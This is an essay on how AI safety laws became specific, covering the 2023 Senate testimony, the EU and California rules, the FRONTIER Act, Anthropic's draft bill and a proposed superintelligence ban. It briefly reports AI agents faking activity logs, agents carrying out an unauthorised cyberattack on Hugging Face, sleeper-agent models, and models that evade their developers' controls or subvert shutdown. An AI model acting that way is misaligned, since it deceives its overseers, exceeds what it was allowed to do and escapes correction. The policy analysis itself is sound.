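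Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one new drugs go through, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, thought existing regulators could oversee AI. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and a requirement that companies assess the effects of those uses.

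Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened the second hearing on 25 July by saying he wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws". According to Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, he wanted this because his constituents kept telling him that AI was scary and he thought Congress had waited too long to regulate social media. He also called the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made to the White House four days earlier "unspecific and unenforceable". He already favoured licences and outside testing.

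Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company had spent six months studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Existing models could supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years. (Twenty-two months later, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave significant help.) He wanted new models to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release.

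Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, asked for licences, independent audits and limits on systems with unacceptable risks. Russell wanted people to have a right to know whether they were dealing with a machine. He also wanted regulators to recall systems that broke the rules, and said it was "no excuse" for developers to claim that preventing bad behaviour was too hard.

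| Witness | Whom would the rule cover? | What must they do? | How can anyone tell? | Who checks? | What happens to those who fail? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Developers above some level of capability or compute | Get a licence; pass tests before release | Tests for dangerous abilities | A new agency and independent auditors | They lose the licence |
| Marcus | Makers of widely used AI | Pass a safety review | A review like that for drugs | A new agency | Recall |
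| Montgomery | Companies with high-risk uses | Assess the effects; be open about using AI | Read the assessments | Existing regulators | Not specified |
| Amodei | Developers of new, more powerful models | Pass safety tests before release | Tests still to be developed | Outside testers and government security experts | No release |
| Bengio | People and organisations with powerful AI | Get a licence; evaluate and reduce harm | Independent audits | Auditors and regulators | Restrictions and liability |
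| Russell | Developers of AI systems | Disclose that a machine is speaking; use the kill switch when required | Outside testing; signs of a break-in or copying | A national agency | Recall |

The last two columns are much fuller than in 2016, though the column on verification is still thin, as the witnesses admitted. Amodei told the senators that the science of testing was "in its infancy" and that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviours before releasing it widely. Bengio said that current methods were not demonstrably safe. Nick Jennings had earlier told MPs much the same about checking systems that learn, but by 2023 the witnesses no longer treated the missing science as a reason to wait. Russell expected provably safe AI to arrive eventually and wanted regulation in the meantime.

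Russell's kill switch also depends on verification. A break-in is a clear trigger, but OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs in 2026, so a developer may not discover a break-in soon enough to act.

Part of the change came from the senators, because witnesses are more specific when a committee wants to draft a bill. Kennedy asked for rules, and Blumenthal had already reached some conclusions. In 2016, by contrast, Ted Cruz had asked the witnesses about China and Elon Musk.

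### Congress after the hearings

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a short framework for a law. It proposed that an independent body license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Congress did not enact the framework.

The Senate's official plan was much closer to the advice of 2016. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed forums with more than 150 participants and published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. Its most definite figure was at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development. On safety, the senators asked committees to work out when the law should require developers to test a model before release. Altman and Amodei had each answered that question a year earlier, so the senators were vague at least partly by choice. They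 came from both parties and wanted a document that all four could sign.

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four former industry insiders. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recommended transparency requirements, outside audits, whistleblower protections and clearer liability rules. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The other witnesses were Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, who had led the paper that introduced model cards, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Such insiders could tell Congress which internal practices a rule needed to cover. A year later, California included whistleblower protections in SB 53.

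Other proposals were still as vague as those of 2016. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knew how to ensure either. Nine years earlier, Matthew Scherer had left "goal alignment" for his hypothetical agency to define, and researchers still had no test for it that a statute could use.

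### The same people, earlier and later

OpenAI's testimony changed a great deal between 2016 and 2023. Greg Brockman asked the Senate for public measurements of AI in 2016, and in 2018 Jack Clark suggested putting one agency in charge of measurement. In 2023 Altman asked for an agency that could stop a release. By then the company had grown from a small non-profit laboratory into the maker of a hugely popular product, and it had given outside testers more attention with GPT-4. It therefore had more experience with testing and much more reason to care what the rules would be.

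In May 2025 Altman took nearly the opposite position, telling another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies could release powerful AI. The politics had changed since 2023. A new administration had revoked President Biden's executive order, and the hearing was about how to beat China. Methods for testing models had improved over the same period, so a lack of techniques can't explain the reversal.

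Clark, by then at Anthropic, was more consistent. At the House hearing in June 2025, he asked for stronger federal capacity to test AI models, much as he had in 2018. When Representative Neal Dunn asked about "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until some signal sets them off, Clark said testing for them would probably take his company a month.

Luke Muehlhauser is a clearer example of someone who became more specific, because he was trying to identify good policies and had no product to sell. Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, wrote in 2020 and 2021 that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the outcome of very powerful AI. In April 2023 he published twelve tentative ideas for US policy, including tracking advanced chips, licensing large computing clusters and frontier models, setting security requirements,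 testing models, reporting incidents, clarifying liability, and being able to shut down a training run quickly.

New research made some of the ideas on Muehlhauser's list easier to specify. Scaling laws helped to justify a licence based on compute, and the first outside tests of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities had appeared a month before the list. But he could have written proposals for incident reporting or liability in 2020. His earlier doubt was about whether a policy would do more good than harm, not how to draft it. By the time of the list, he was confident enough to suggest policies, but most of them would still have needed numbers and definitions before they could become law.

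### When techniques reached the law

The time between researchers developing a technique and legislators using it varies too much for missing techniques to have been the main obstacle. If they had been, legislators should have used each one fairly soon after it became available.

| Technique | When it was available | Early binding use for general-purpose models | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident reporting | Decades before 2016, in aviation | EU AI Act, 2024 | Decades |
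| Model cards | 2018 | EU AI Act, 2024 (similar documents); SB 53, 2025 (by name) | 6 to 7 years |
| Published trends in training compute | May 2018 | US executive order, October 2023 | About 5 years |
| Outside tests of a major model for dangerous abilities | March 2023 | US executive order, October 2023 (reporting of test results) | 7 months |
| Company safety frameworks | September 2023 | SB 53, September 2025 | 2 years |

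All these uses fall within about two years, although the techniques differ in age by decades, so something besides the techniques must have changed around 2023. This argument is weaker for rules whose subjects are themselves recent. Few companies sold general-purpose models before 2020, so a rule on documenting them would have covered little. Nobody in 2018 could have required a company to follow a kind of safety framework that did not yet exist.

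ChatGPT is the most obvious explanation for the change. It reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and legislators could try it themselves. It also affected experts. Bengio told the senators in July 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had led him to think human-level AI might be only years or decades away, rather than the decades or centuries he had previously expected.

ChatGPT probably explains only part of why the EU adopted specific rules for general-purpose AI. EU governments had been discussing the subject since 2021, so ChatGPT did not put it on the agenda. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a version of the AI Act that included rules for general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out later how the requirements would apply. A year later, negotiators had agreed on separate duties and a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.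 ChatGPT probably made them keener to settle the details, and research on scaling gave them a number they could use for the threshold.

### Visible harm

Visible harm has sometimes produced a specific rule quickly. The EU banned "nudification" systems within a year of the outcry over Grok. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on model containment to a federal bill, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

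But visible harm doesn't explain the laws on frontier models very well. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules and SB 53 mostly address catastrophes that have not happened. Biased software was already harming people in 2016, yet Congress passed no general law against it. Visible harm seems most likely to lead to a law when legislators can describe the harmful act exactly and a few companies are plainly responsible for it.

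### Companies' interest in rules they can meet

AI companies have a commercial reason to support specific rules that match what they already do, because such rules cost them little and may burden a competitor that does less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers American state bills up to June 2026, found that the strongest bills had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. California's SB 1047, a stronger bill that was vetoed, and SB 53, a more modest one that became law, fit this pattern closely.

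Interviews suggest how companies influence regulation. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. These are opinions from a small group, and they don't show that a company changed any particular clause.

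The commercial explanation accounts for the content of the laws better than for their timing. It also depends partly on the techniques. In 2016, companies could not lobby for a law requiring safety frameworks, because they had none. Once several companies had written frameworks, legislators could require the others to do the same, and those several already had documents that would satisfy much of the law.

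### More people who could draft a rule

By 2023 legislators also had many more specialists to help them. In October that year Politico reported that Horizon, a non-profit funded by Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the advisers drew attention to distant catastrophes and favoured rules that would suit the leading companies. In California, three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047. One was an arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit founded in 2022.

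Specialists can turn a general worry into clauses and find the weak clauses in someone else's bill. Their numbers grew partly because donors and governments had become more worried about AI, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other causes. Britain is a useful case because it has had unusually many specialists.

### Britain

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said in 2016 that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation. In August 2023 its successor urged the government to include a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in its next legislative programme. It gave the modest example of a duty on existing regulators to have regard to the five principles in the government's March 2023 white paper. Ministers did not introduce a bill. That November they instead set up the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models.

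The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won a large majority that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a new government's plans, the government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not name a bill. It had not introduced one by the end of 2025, although a member of the House of Lords had proposed a private member's bill with little chance of becoming law.

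The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay, because ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Musicians and other artists had been fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission.

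Britain had good tests, expert staff, a majority in Parliament and an election promise, but the government still produced no bill in its first year and a half. California had no comparable testing institute when it passed SB 53. Technical capacity makes a specific rule possible, but a government also has to want the rule more than it fears the consequences. Britain's voluntary arrangement may have weakened the argument for a law, because its testing institute was already getting access to many of the models without one.

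### The FRONTIER Act

The dispute over state AI laws has given Congress a reason to write federal ones. AI companies would rather follow one national law than many state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. Anyone who wants to override state laws now has to offer federal rules in return. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was nearly 300 pages long, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the much shorter FRONTIER Act back to it.

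Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It is the main bill in Congress on the safety of frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
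| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; have an outsider audit compliance every year |
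| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed evaluator to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

The bill restores the yearly audit that California dropped after SB 1047. It also lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not escape its duties by writing a vague one. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", at first for up to 45 days. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

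The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It includes loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company might argue that it had not lost control of a model it could still switch off.

The bill sets its hardest standard for the top tier. Evaluators must judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which no existing test can settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. An evaluator who estimates a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would expect a loss of $10 billion and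 approve the safeguards, while one who estimates 1 percent would expect a loss of $100 billion and reject them.

The drafters deal with this by regulating the evaluators. Anyone who wants a licence to evaluate must propose benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Commerce Department must find them adequate. The department must revoke the licence if new technology makes the methods obsolete. This would keep tests up to date better than naming a specific test in the statute, but the department would need enough expertise to tell an adequate method from a poor one.

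The compute threshold is less adaptable because the department could raise it but not lower it, even though better training methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. The revenue test also has a gap, as in California, because a company with no product to sell, like Safe Superintelligence, would have only the basic duties however much it spent on AI.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state laws.

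### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It uses some of the same figures as SB 53. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

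The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on who evaluates models and what happens after an evaluation. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that evaluators would need no licence and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

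There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since an administration could use an emergency power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim himself says the executive branch has targeted Anthropic. The absence of any standards for evaluators is harder to defend, because it would not protect a company from political attack. Hashim does prefer the draft to the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research.

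An Anthropic spokesperson described the draft's proposals as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. After critics objected, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will revise the bill. The draft is more specific than Amodei's 2023 testimony, adding numbers and a deadline, but much less demanding. He had wanted models to pass safety tests before anyone could release them, whereas under the draft a company could sell a model after a bad evaluation unless a judge stopped it.

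### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter bill on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out penalties of up to 20 years in prison for a person who broke the ban and the "corporate death penalty" for a company. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

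It is much less clear what the bill would ban. Its definition of superintelligence would include any system that matches or exceeds "human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert in each field, or how many tasks make a broad range. Scherer warned in 2016 about definitions that compare machines with people. The problem is more pressing now because the best models already do better than most people on many written tests.

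A second part of the definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Nobody can safely test for that directly, so an enforcer would need to look for earlier signs. Under the bill, the new department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their development and use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes most regulation of this kind, but the cyberattack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out without anyone's authorisation, supports its point. Supporters of a ban may see that attack as a reason to act now, but a court would still have to decide whether one such attack makes a whole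 model illegal or only shows that its developer failed to contain it.
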